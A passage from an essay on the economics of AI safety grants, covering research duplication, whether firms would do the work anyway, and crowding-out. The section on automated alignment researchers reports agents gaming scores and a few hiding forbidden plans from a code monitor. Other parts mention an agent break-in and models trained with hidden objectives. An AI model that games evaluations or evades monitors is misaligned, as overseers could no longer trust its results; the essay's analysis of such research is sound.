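new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

where R is this year's research spending, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. (Jones is the economist who later estimated how much to spend on AI's existential risk.) If λ is below 1, doubling this year's research less than doubles this year's ideas, because some researchers do the same work. They call this the "stepping on toes" effect. It can happen by accident, when two people independently find the same improvement to an inkjet printer, or on purpose, when companies race for a patent. The other exponent, φ, is for the effect of past ideas on new ones. It is positive if old discoveries help and negative if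 the best ones have already gone.

The next dollar adds λ times as much as the average dollar spent that year. Doubling the number of researchers produces 41 per cent more ideas if λ is 0.5, but only 15 per cent more if λ is 0.2.

Jones and Williams put λ at about 0.5 or higher for American industry. Using cautious figures, they multiplied the return on research (30 per cent) by research spending as a share of output (2.2 per cent), then divided by productivity growth (1.25 per cent). They knew of one estimate near 0.2, but it relied on patent counts, which they considered unreliable. Neither estimate comes from AI safety, where researchers publish more freely than inkjet engineers but firms keep much of their work private.

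A field can have heavy duplication and still be underfunded. In Jones and Williams's typical case with λ at 0.5, the best level of research spending for society was about 1.7 times what companies would choose, mainly because inventors capture only part of the benefit of their inventions. Companies spend slightly too much only when λ falls to about 0.25.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how research productivity has changed over time. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Keeping up the doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher contributes less than an eighteenth as much to it. The paper also reports sharp declines in research productivity across various other industries, products and firms.

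The 18-fold figure covers decades in which engineers used up the easier ideas, so it reflects φ as well as λ and doesn't isolate duplication. It also describes the average researcher, not the next one, and depends on the unit. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. A doubling today adds far more components to a chip than a doubling in 1971 did, so researchers would appear to have become more productive if output were measured in components. AI safety has no agreed measure like chip density, so a donor has to borrow λ from other fields and treat it as a guess.

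### When the next dollar does more than the last

The logarithmic rule is meant for people who know almost nothing about a problem. It would have overvalued early spending on a Covid vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, so the rule would have put a very high value on the first few million dollars, even though going from $1 million to $2 million could never have vaccinated billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion might have made a real difference. Cotton-Barratt gives the general case of a project that combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work, which nobody can finish for less than 1,000 units, however clever they are.

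Small organisations also have fixed costs. Suppose a new nonprofit needs $600,000 a year for a manager, an office and an engineer who keeps the computers running. Its first $1 million pays for $400,000 of research, and its second pays for $1 million of research. The large firms have already covered their fixed costs, so they can spend nearly all of an extra million on research.

A team can be too small to produce useful results. An outside investigation like grant B might need an engineer to run a model through thousands of conversations and a biologist to judge whether its answers are dangerous. With only the engineer, the nonprofit would have transcripts that nobody on the team could assess. Too little computing power can cause the same problem. If a behaviour appears only in models above a certain size, a group with half the money needed to train one learns nothing about it.

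A donor who doesn't know the minimum a study needs can still estimate the chance that a donation will cover it. If the study is equally likely to need any amount up to $4 million, $1 million has a 25 per cent chance of being enough. If the budget clearly shows that the study needs $3 million and nobody else is giving, $1 million buys nothing.

Returns on a problem still fall even when an organisation working on it gets more research from each extra dollar. The nonprofit's second million may buy two and a half times as much research as its first, but if the world has already spent $1 billion on the problem, that raises the gain only from 0.007 points to less than 0.02.

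### What automated research does to these estimates

The cost of research effort is falling because AI agents can now do some of the work. If agents raised the effective effort on a problem tenfold, then under the logarithmic rule another dollar's worth of the same work would add a tenth as much value as before.

Anthropic has tested how well AI agents can do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that agents outperformed human researchers in a study of how to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) later extended the work to ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts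 that disguise a harmful request).

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix one failure at a time in small models that anyone can download. Four agents surveyed the literature, then five worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After a monitoring system approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score for the other agents to read.

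The score measured what share of the gap between the original model's results and perfect results a method closed, combined across three to five public tests. A method that failed to improve results on even one of the tests scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they didn't let the agents copy behaviour from a stronger model.

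Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to simulated conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

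The comparison favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted an idea and had no chance to improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. For deception, Anthropic's summary gives 85 per cent for the agents and 20 per cent for the humans, but the human figure is an average of six researchers' proposals. Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

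An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues also gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. Starting from a human idea made no difference. But all the agents had read the same literature, most of it written by people. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods built on one published technique, and when the researchers removed the literature survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. That drop comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that agents are better at improving existing research than at replacing it.

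Agents do well elsewhere when they have a score to improve. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that the best of four agents beat published scientific baselines by an average of 10.4 per cent over 20 benchmarks, though a few large successes account for much of the gain. Whole papers are harder to judge. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the best agent's papers had an average score of 5.45, and about a fifth of them passed the acceptance threshold. On the same scale, human submissions to a leading machine-learning conference averaged 5.34 if rejected and 5.59 if accepted. That gap is only a quarter of a point, so the scores are a weak measure of a paper's quality.

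Many safety problems have no test that scores progress. Chen and colleagues picked failures with public tests, and acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to check. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test, and others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that on such problems, agents could produce convincing research with serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent intends to deceive. A firm that trained its next model using this research would wrongly believe it had made the model safe.

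Another worry is cheating, which Chen and colleagues found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. The monitor relied partly on agents revealing their plans in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

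Firms can also use agents where outsiders can't. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its usual safety training. A grant would not have given a nonprofit access to that version. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap on a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

This study makes Grant A look worse if the nonprofit plans to have three people improve a known method's score on a public test. A firm can run hundreds of attempts at the same task for a few thousand dollars. Anthropic has released its code, so the nonprofit can use agents too, but so can everyone else. The same $1 million might do more if the three researchers built a test for a failure that nobody can yet measure, because agents at every firm could then work on that failure.

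## Would the firms have done the same work anyway?

Grant A did badly in the table mainly because of one guess, that a firm had a 90 per cent chance of producing the same result six months later. There is a simple commercial argument for putting that chance, q, even closer to 100 per cent.

Large AI firms gain from some kinds of safety research. If a model helps a customer commit a crime, the firm may lose sales, face a lawsuit or provoke new regulation. A sensible firm therefore funds safety research until another dollar would earn just as much from making its models more capable. Any safety project with a higher return to the firm than that will happen with or without a donor. If a nonprofit does the project instead, the firm saves money, but the counterfactual impact is roughly zero.

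The argument that firms would have done the same work anyway applies to work that anyone selling a model has to do, such as training it not to take harmful actions. Research that might prevent a catastrophe but does nothing for sales, such as an ambitious theory of how to build a safe system, is outside its scope. People who make the argument accept that it mattered less in the past, because firms had little commercial reason to work on extreme risks until incidents such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

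Even if its premises are true, the argument doesn't show that firms will do all the safety work that is commercially useful. Suppose a firm earns $1.50 from each extra dollar it spends on capabilities. Six of its possible safety projects would earn more than that, but a seventh would earn only $1.40, so the firm spends the money on capabilities instead. A donor who pays for the seventh project funds work the firm would not have done. That project may even do more good than one the firm chose, because the firm counts only the harm it would have to pay for.

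### Four assumptions

The argument also depends on firms knowing which research will be profitable, and often they don't. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, years before either had a chatbot to sell. The firms did that work, but probably not because they had calculated what it would earn.

*AI safety has 12 months left*, an opinion piece, argues that the AI safety movement bet that users, regulators and investors would reward a focus on safety, and lost. If the piece is right and safety doesn't pay, firms leave a lot of useful safety research undone, which makes a grant more valuable.

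The second assumption is that firms share what they find. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons why they might not. Publishing a result may help competitors build better products or help an attacker get round a safeguard, and sometimes nobody at the firm wants to spend a month writing the paper.

Secrecy can change the estimate a lot. Suppose three firms could use grant A's result, but only one is working on it. That firm still has a 90 per cent chance of producing the result in six months, but only a 30 per cent chance of producing and publishing it by then. The uncovered share, c, is still 0.25 for that firm. For the other two, c is 1 − 0.3 × (1 − 6/36), or 0.75. Weighting the three firms equally gives an average of 0.58, more than twice the original figure. But if all three are secretly working on the result, the average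 goes back to 0.25.

The third assumption, that the firm's version would be as good, is least plausible for tests of a firm's own models. Delaney and colleagues point out that governments increasingly expect such tests, which gives firms a reason to design them but also to make them easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves this, because a firm can choose one with easier tests. They conclude that governments and philanthropists may need to support this research no matter how much of it firms do.

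Finally, extra funding can add value by producing a result sooner, even if a firm is certain to produce it eventually. If the result stays useful for a year, having it three months early is worth a quarter of its value.

### What the firms publish

A donor can get a rough idea of what firms would do anyway from the firms' published work. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the firms' websites, and they searched an online archive for papers whose first author worked at one of the firms. They sorted the papers into categories and considered whether research in each would improve a firm's reputation, help it deal with regulation, or make its models more useful.

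| Topic | Papers | Share | Firms' incentives | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | 39% | Strong: models become more helpful and less offensive | Stays popular |
| Interpretability | 19 | 24% | Mixed: helps with hiring and perhaps regulation | Stays popular |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | 13% | Strong: opens up high-stakes markets | Stays popular |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Strong: regulators want them | Stays popular |
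| Power-seeking | 3 | 4% | Weak until models are more capable | Some growth |
| Honesty | 3 | 4% | Strong: customers want reliable answers | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Weak: little use for current products | Stays neglected |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Moderate: also helps with privacy law | Some growth |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | 1% | Weak: bad publicity and legal risk | Stays neglected |
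| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Mixed: useful, but blame is hard to assign | Stays neglected |
| Controlling untrusted models | 0 | 0% | Weak, but nothing stands in the way | Some growth |

Nearly two thirds of the papers were about human feedback or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The commercial argument fits most human feedback work well, but that category also includes debate between AI systems, which is still too speculative to improve a product soon. Delaney and colleagues expect firms to concentrate on methods that are nearly ready, so a donor could find a neglected project even in the most popular category.

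Firms have almost no commercial reason to build deliberately misaligned test models. Researchers give such a model a known fault, such as a habit of deceiving its users, and study whether safety training removes it, much as biologists study a disease in mice. Customers who read about the model may not realize that the firm made it deceptive on purpose. The results may also encourage regulation, and a court might be more willing to find a firm negligent if its own research had shown how its products could go wrong.

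These counts leave out everything the firms kept private. That probably matters most for robustness, because publishing a defence can show attackers how to beat it. The incentive analysis is meant to fill the gap, but it only shows what a firm has reason to study, which may differ from what its staff are doing. Most of Google DeepMind's work on safeguards is unpublished, so a donor who relied on papers alone would set q too low.

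The count of zero for multi-agent safety (the study of what can go wrong when AI systems interact) is also misleading. Google DeepMind had already built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI systems cooperate, but the search missed it. The company also has a team for game theory and multi-agent research. Senior people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sit on the board of a foundation that supports research on cooperation between AI systems. The search matched certain words in titles and counted only papers with a first author at one of the firms, so it could easily miss relevant work.

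A neglected topic is not necessarily a good one to fund. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had long championed theoretical work on the nature of agents, moved away from it because it no longer expected significant results in time. Another branch of safety by design, which seeks mathematical guarantees about AI systems, had £59 million from a British government agency. Both would look neglected to a donor who counted only the firms' papers. For grant C, the institute's change of direction is a reason to lower u, the use value. The government funding is a reason to lower c, because a group with that money could produce the result instead.

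### Did the neglected topics stay neglected?

Delaney and colleagues expected slow progress on deliberately misaligned models, multi-agent safety and safety by design unless someone outside the firms funded the work. They were wrong about deliberately misaligned models, or at least the firms quickly changed their minds about working on them.

In March 2025, six months after that forecast, Anthropic published a study in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth failed, as it could only question the model through an interface, like an outside investigator. In June 2025 OpenAI published work on models that misbehaved on other subjects after being trained to give wrong answers on a narrow one.

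Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic might continue this research against its commercial interests, since its researchers had pioneered it. OpenAI's study is harder to reconcile with their forecast. The forecasters left the values of firms' staff and leaders out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how those values would affect the choice of research. That was reasonable, but it may be why the forecast failed. A researcher who is worried about deceptive AI may want to build a deceptive model even if doing so is against the firm's commercial interests.

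The forecasts for the other two topics have held up better. Google DeepMind's safety agenda of April 2025 concentrated on misuse and on models with the wrong goals. It largely set aside harms from interactions between many people or AI systems, and it assumed that developers would keep building AI in broadly the current way. But an agenda doesn't list everything a company does, and firms have more reason to study groups of agents now that they sell agents that work together.

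In September 2024, a q of 0.1 for a project on misaligned models would have looked reasonable to a donor, but it was probably too low. Still, firms can work on a topic without duplicating a particular project. If a nonprofit had planned to study deception in medical advice, Anthropic's work on a different hidden objective would have covered only part of that project. A donor can use counts by topic as a starting point for q, then ask firms about the specific result.

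### Research on models that people already use

Outsiders seem to have more room to contribute once a product is on sale. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five AI companies and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies focused on shaping and testing models before release and paid less attention to what happened afterwards.

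Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words associated with high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities' papers mentioned them. After adjusting for shared authorship, the universities produced about 2.3 times as many papers on generative AI as the companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 compared with 8). None of the papers in the sample covered addiction to AI companions.

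These figures are rough. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and a paper that mentions finance may be about forecasting share prices rather than safety. A language model sorted the safety papers into categories, and the dataset left out a highly cited OpenAI paper on human feedback. The definition of safety also differs from that of Delaney and colleagues, who focused on large-scale accidents and misuse. A donor who worries mainly about extinction might not want to fund a study of medical chatbots, even if no firm would do one.

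A firm may have both the strongest reason to avoid a question and the only data that could answer it. To find out whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier, a researcher would want months of real conversations. The firm has them, but its lawyers would prefer not to know the answer. Strauss and colleagues want companies to give accredited researchers protected access to such records. Until they do, q may be close to zero for some questions, but output per dollar is also very low because outsiders can't get the data.

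Strauss and colleagues found that public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons, or that its staff have moved from pure research to Gemini. If it is holding papers back, q for a public result has fallen even though the company still does the research. If staff have moved, the company may not be doing the research at all.

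Another nonprofit could also duplicate the work a grant funds. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research moving from universities to AI companies and to nonprofits that have more resources and work faster. A donor who asks only the three large firms about their plans might miss a nonprofit team doing the same work with someone else's funding.

### How often two groups find the same thing

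The sociologist Robert Merton thought that simultaneous discovery was the rule and that a discovery with only one discoverer needed explaining. As John Hedley Brooke recounts in the London Review of Books, Merton noticed how anxious scientists were to be first. He took this as evidence that someone else would have made many of the lone discoveries if the first discoverer had been slower. For example, someone else would have published Darwin's theory if Darwin had not.

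Studies of research in other fields suggest that they usually would not, because scientists rarely duplicate each other's discoveries. *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the evidence by New Things Under the Sun, describes a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists. In that survey, 63 per cent said another scientist had published their result first at least once in their careers, but only 1.2 per cent said this had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of it happening at some point during a project was about 2.5 per cent. A later study looked at structural biologists, who file their results in a shared database before publication, and found that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

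If the chance that someone else will publish a result is a constant 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody else will publish it in the next 20 years is 54 to 67 per cent. Researchers on each side of the Cold War went decades without making some of the discoveries the other side had made. Persi Diaconis, an American mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague introduced him to a body of work on such problems.

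Important ideas attract more competition if people can tell in advance that they are important. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. New Things Under the Sun uses the example of an important paper where someone else has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the same result, which leaves a 12 per cent chance that nobody else finds it in 20 years.

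A donor can turn these yearly chances into c without guessing q and t separately. If other people would produce the result at a constant rate of h per year, the chance that nobody has done so after x years is e^(−hx). Averaging that over the result's useful life of T years gives

c = (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

For an ordinary paper that stays useful for three years, a 2.5 per cent yearly chance makes q about 7 per cent and t about 18 months on average, which gives a c of 0.96 in the earlier formula. A 10 per cent yearly chance raises q to 27 per cent and lowers c to 0.86. The yearly chance has to be about 73 per cent, roughly 30 times the rate for an ordinary paper, to bring c down to the 0.25 used for grant A. A chance that high is believable only if the donor knows that a capable team is already doing the work, and a fashionable topic isn't enough evidence of that.

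These rates may still be too low for AI, where news travels quickly. *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos?* (2011), an essay on mathematical discoveries, models the arrival of a second proof as a random process. Once news of the first proof has spread, nobody can make an independent discovery. If other groups would produce a result at a rate of r per year and news takes w years to spread, the chance of an independent second discovery is

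1 − e^(−rw)

Suppose 3 per cent of AI safety results had such a twin, as in the older fields, but news spread in a month instead of a year. The underlying chance that someone else would produce a given result would then be about 31 per cent a year, and c over three years would be 0.61. Nobody has measured the rate of twins in AI safety, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that twins can be rare even when a grant's result would have arrived soon without the grant, because researchers usually move on to something else when they read that someone has solved their problem.

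### Sparse autoencoders

In autumn 2023, two AI safety groups were doing very similar work on the same problem in interpretability. A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model uses overlapping combinations of neurons to store more concepts than it has neurons. This makes it hard to tell what the model is representing by looking at one neuron at a time.

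A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping concepts. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each snapshot of the model's activity as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + a₃g₃ + …

Here x is the snapshot, each g is a feature, and each a is that feature's strength. "Sparse" means most of the a's are zero in any one snapshot. If the method works, a person can look at what switches a feature on and recognise a single idea, such as text in Arabic.

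In mid-September 2023, a small independent group released a paper that applied this method to Pythia-70M, a small language model that anyone can download. On 4 October, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same kind of result in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They split the 512 neurons of a model with only one layer into more than 4,000 features.

Anthropic's paper appeared less than three weeks after the independent one. Its roughly two dozen authors must have done most of their work before they could have read the independent paper. So for the central finding, q was close to 1 and t was about 0.6 months. With a useful life of 36 months, c is 0.6/36, or roughly 0.02. If a donor had paid $1 million for the independent paper, the uncovered part of its central finding would have been worth about $20,000.

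That estimate is probably too low. The two papers weren't identical, and other researchers could download the independent group's model and repeat its experiments. If a third of the independent paper's value came from things Anthropic didn't provide, and c for that third is 0.5, then c for the whole paper rises to about 0.18.

Outside work may also have influenced Anthropic earlier than the publication dates suggest. Researchers outside the large firms had posted preliminary results with sparse autoencoders in December 2022. If those results prompted Anthropic's project, outside work may have brought the finding forward by as much as ten months, and c for that work could be 10/36, or 0.28. But Anthropic had published its own research on overlapping concepts in 2022, and its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity* credits earlier work in neuroscience, machine learning and statistics. Two groups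 that read the same literature could easily have had the same idea independently.

A fair estimate for this case is a q of at least 0.9, a t of 0.6 to 10 months, and a c of 0.02 to 0.35. Grant A's c of 0.25 is within that range but towards the generous end. The case is well known partly because two groups published at the same time, so a donor shouldn't treat it as typical. For a random interpretability paper, q is probably much lower.

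The value of the grant depends at least as much on how well the method worked. Two groups arriving at the same idea is evidence that it was obvious to experts at the time, but not that it would work. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave the method a lower priority. A donor in 2023 could have estimated c perfectly and still have overvalued the project, because u turned out lower than most people in the field had hoped. The method isn't useless, though. Some of the teams that searched for the objective Anthropic had hidden in a model used it.

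### Did the safety community bring interpretability forward?

People also disagree about whether the firms would have taken up interpretability at all without the AI safety community. Sceptics think they would, since customers don't like relying on a black box. Delaney and colleagues add that some governments may require AI systems to explain their decisions, and that firms may find it easier to improve models they understand.

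Supporters of the community point to Chris Olah, who largely founded and named mechanistic interpretability and later co-founded Anthropic. They also point to differences between firms. Delaney and colleagues credit Anthropic with 12 of the interpretability papers in their sample (they give the total as both 17 and 19). OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had customers and regulators to satisfy, so if commercial demand explained most of this research, Anthropic shouldn't have produced so much more of it than its larger rivals. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain the difference.

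I find this persuasive as an account of who did the work, but weaker as evidence that nobody else would have done it.

People who worried about AI chose to study interpretability early. But Anthropic published its results, which gave its rivals less reason to produce their own, so their low output doesn't show what they would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

Evidence of progress in interpretability doesn't show whether firms would have done the same work anyway. Anthropic's hidden-objective study suggests that the tools can help find a fault, although sceptics reply that Anthropic had planted the fault itself. Even if the tools worked completely, they might have appeared a year or two later without the safety community. If they also help firms build more capable models, as Delaney and colleagues think they might, getting them earlier could do some harm as well as good.

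The community may have brought the whole field forward by several years, and if so, the people who started it had a large effect. A donor choosing a grant now doesn't have to settle whether that happened. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have interpretability teams, so q for the next interpretability paper depends on what those teams plan to do next.

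## Does outside funding displace the firms' own effort?

The grant can also change a firm's plans. If a safety team at Google DeepMind hears that a nonprofit has the money to build a tool the team needs, it may wait for the tool, and its managers may decide the team doesn't need another engineer. The offset share, s, accounts for such reactions, though the 0.2 in the table for grant A was only a guess.

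A grant could reduce other safety work in three ways. A firm that gets safety research free may spend less of its own money on safety. A nonprofit may hire people who would otherwise have done safety work elsewhere. And research that prevents embarrassing failures may make firms and governments less worried, and so less willing to pay for more safety research.

### Free research and the firm's budget

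Suppose a nonprofit uses grant A to publish a good way of checking a model's written reasoning, and a firm then cancels its own study, freeing one researcher for a year. The cancelled study is already counted in c, so s depends only on what the researcher does next. Grant A pays for three researchers for a year, so one researcher's year is about a third of a unit. If she moves to another safety problem with the same c and u as grant A, she adds 1/3 × 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.04 of a unit, which is half the grant's estimated effect of 0.08. If she joins a team that makes models more capable, she adds nothing to safety, and a donor who thinks faster progress is dangerous should subtract something.

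The amount to subtract for displaced effort is probably small. Employing one fewer researcher would save a firm the $600,000 assumed earlier, which would make no visible difference to a company that spends billions of dollars on AI.

Firms don't publish their safety budgets, so outsiders can't see whether those budgets fall when a nonprofit does useful work. But economists have spent decades studying a similar question, whether companies do less research when governments pay for more. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 35 years of research on this question. In 11 of the 33 sets of results, public money replaced some private money overall. The table gives the count for each type of study.

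| Data | Firms or smaller units | Industries or countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States only | 7 of 12 | 2 of 9 |
| Other countries | 2 of 7 | 0 of 5 |

Studies of whole industries and countries rarely find that public money replaces private spending, but David and colleagues give two reasons to be cautious about this result. A scientific breakthrough attracts both public and private money, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. Public spending can also push up researchers' pay, so that companies spend more without getting more research. Studies of single firms, on the other hand, can miss the benefit to other firms that learn from the publicly funded work.

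Estimates from the industry studies in the review also range widely, from 8 cents of private research lost for each extra public dollar to 74 cents gained. Edwin Mansfield and Lorne Switzer interviewed research executives at 25 firms about energy technology and found that an extra government dollar led companies to add 6 cents of their own over two years, while a one-dollar cut led them to cut 44 cents over three. If AI firms responded the same way, a donor who started a programme and then abandoned it could leave them doing less safety research than before.

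Most of these studies are about governments paying companies to do research, whereas a grant to a nonprofit gives firms research results but no money. Only two studies in the review resemble the nonprofit case. James Adams surveyed 208 industrial laboratories and found that publicly funded academic research led them to spend more on following academic research, but not on learning from other companies. Andrew Toole, one of the review's authors, studied drug companies and found that a 10 per cent larger stock of public basic research led them to spend about 5 per cent more on their own research. However, that increase took six to eight years, and a result in AI safety may be out of date after three.

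### Two better-designed studies

It is hard to tell whether public research causes private research, because governments tend to fund areas that already look promising. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem using the way the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research funder, awards grants. Committees score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Some research areas happen to have more applications just above the cutoff than just below it. The researchers looked at applications within 25 places of the cutoff, assumed that an area would normally win half of them, and treated anything more as a windfall. The windfalls were close to random, so any extra patents that followed were probably due to the money.

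An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led companies to take out 2.7 more patents in that area, with a plausible range from about zero to more than five. This count includes patents that didn't cite any NIH-funded work, so it would have been zero if companies had cut their own research enough to cancel the benefit. A simpler comparison gave 3.2 patents with a much smaller margin of error, but it does less to rule out the possibility that the NIH gave more money to areas that were already promising.

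Patents measure companies' output rather than their spending. Azoulay and colleagues point out that companies could patent more while spending less, for instance because they learned from NIH research which ideas to drop. A donor to AI safety shouldn't mind if a firm's safety budget falls for that reason, since what matters is the total amount of useful safety work.

More of the extra patents were for other diseases than for the one the NIH had paid to study. A safety grant could have similar side effects, some of them commercial. For example, a method for finding out why a model lies might also help a firm improve the model's arithmetic.

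Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025), in *The intellectual spoils of war?*, found that when a government increases its research funding by 10 per cent, private research spending rises by 5 to 6 per cent. They used data on industries in rich countries and on individual French firms. They relied on predicted changes in defence research spending, which are less likely than other spending to follow an industry's commercial prospects. In an industry where the government spends $100 million and companies spend $200 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $10 million to $12 million.

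### Why AI safety may be different

Drug companies and arms manufacturers can sell what they develop from public research. Novartis, for example, drew on decades of government-funded work on gene mutations to develop Gleevec, a leukaemia treatment. That research gave the company a reason to spend its own money, because it still had to turn the findings into a drug. But if a nonprofit gives an AI firm a finished test for deception, the firm may have nothing more to pay for.

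The effect on a firm's budget probably depends on whether a project only identifies a problem or also solves it. If a nonprofit shows that a model behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched, the firm may need to hire people to fix the problem. If the nonprofit also supplies the fix, the firm can use it instead of developing its own. Grant A is closer to the second case and grant B to the first, which is one reason to give A a higher s.

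A single $1 million grant may also be too small to affect a firm's budget, since a manager setting next year's headcount is unlikely to know about it. A donor who gave $100 million a year would have more reason to worry about displacing firms' spending. For grant A, even an s of 0.2 seems rather high if s covers only the firms' budgets.

### OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project

In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which pays outsiders to do AI safety research. If firms simply took free research and cut their own spending, OpenAI would have had no reason to pay for more of it. According to Business Today, the gift brought the fund to more than £27 million, so about a fifth of the total came from OpenAI. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing power and expert advice.

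OpenAI explained that large AI firms are well placed to do research that needs a lot of computing power and access to advanced models, while outsiders can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". The fund supports work in fields such as economics, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI also said that today's main methods might stop working as AI advances, so it made sense to support research that would still matter if they did. OpenAI had no say in which projects the fund chose, and its money let the fund support more of the proposals that had passed review.

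The gift suggests that outside research can attract a firm's money. A public body had already set up the fund and a way of judging proposals, so OpenAI could add to it without hiring anyone to run a grants programme. A donor who pays for the dull early work of setting up such a fund may therefore bring in more money later. (Whether such a gift leads other donors to give less is a separate question, which belongs in f.)

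The gift is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's own safety budget. The company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in the same month. The two decisions may be unrelated, but a firm that wanted to move speculative research elsewhere could do so by closing a team and giving money to universities. The gift was also small enough that OpenAI might have made it for the publicity alone. If OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff cost $600,000 each a year, the gift equals about three weeks of their pay.

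### Whether there are enough researchers

Extra money produces extra research only if someone is available to do it. David and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Austan Goolsbee, who found that when the American government spent more on research, the average pay of scientists and engineers rose significantly. He concluded that much of the money went to people who would have done research anyway, and that the higher salaries led companies to do less research.

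The size of this effect depends on how easily new people can enter the field and how readily other employers give up when salaries rise. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in pay increases the number of people willing to do safety research by a per cent, and reduces the number other employers want to hire by b per cent. Then the share of a grant's new posts that adds to the total number of researchers is

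a / (a + b)

If a is 0.5 and b is 1, only a third of the new posts are additional. Of grant A's three researchers, one is new to the field and the other two leave gaps at other organisations. If the field has 600 researchers who cost $300,000 each, the grant raises their pay by about 0.3 per cent, or about $600,000 a year across the whole field.

Nobody has measured a or b for AI safety. In the first few months a may be close to zero, because a newcomer needs time to learn the field. Over several years it is probably much higher, as students notice the jobs and change their plans. The effect also depends on which employers lose researchers. If the two researchers would otherwise have worked on improving a firm's coding assistant, safety research has gained all three people.

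A donor can often learn more from the proposal than from the formula. If the planned hires are three people who have just finished a training programme and have no other offers, s is close to zero. If the nonprofit plans to "recruit senior talent from leading labs", the donor should ask what those people are working on now.

### A move into a firm

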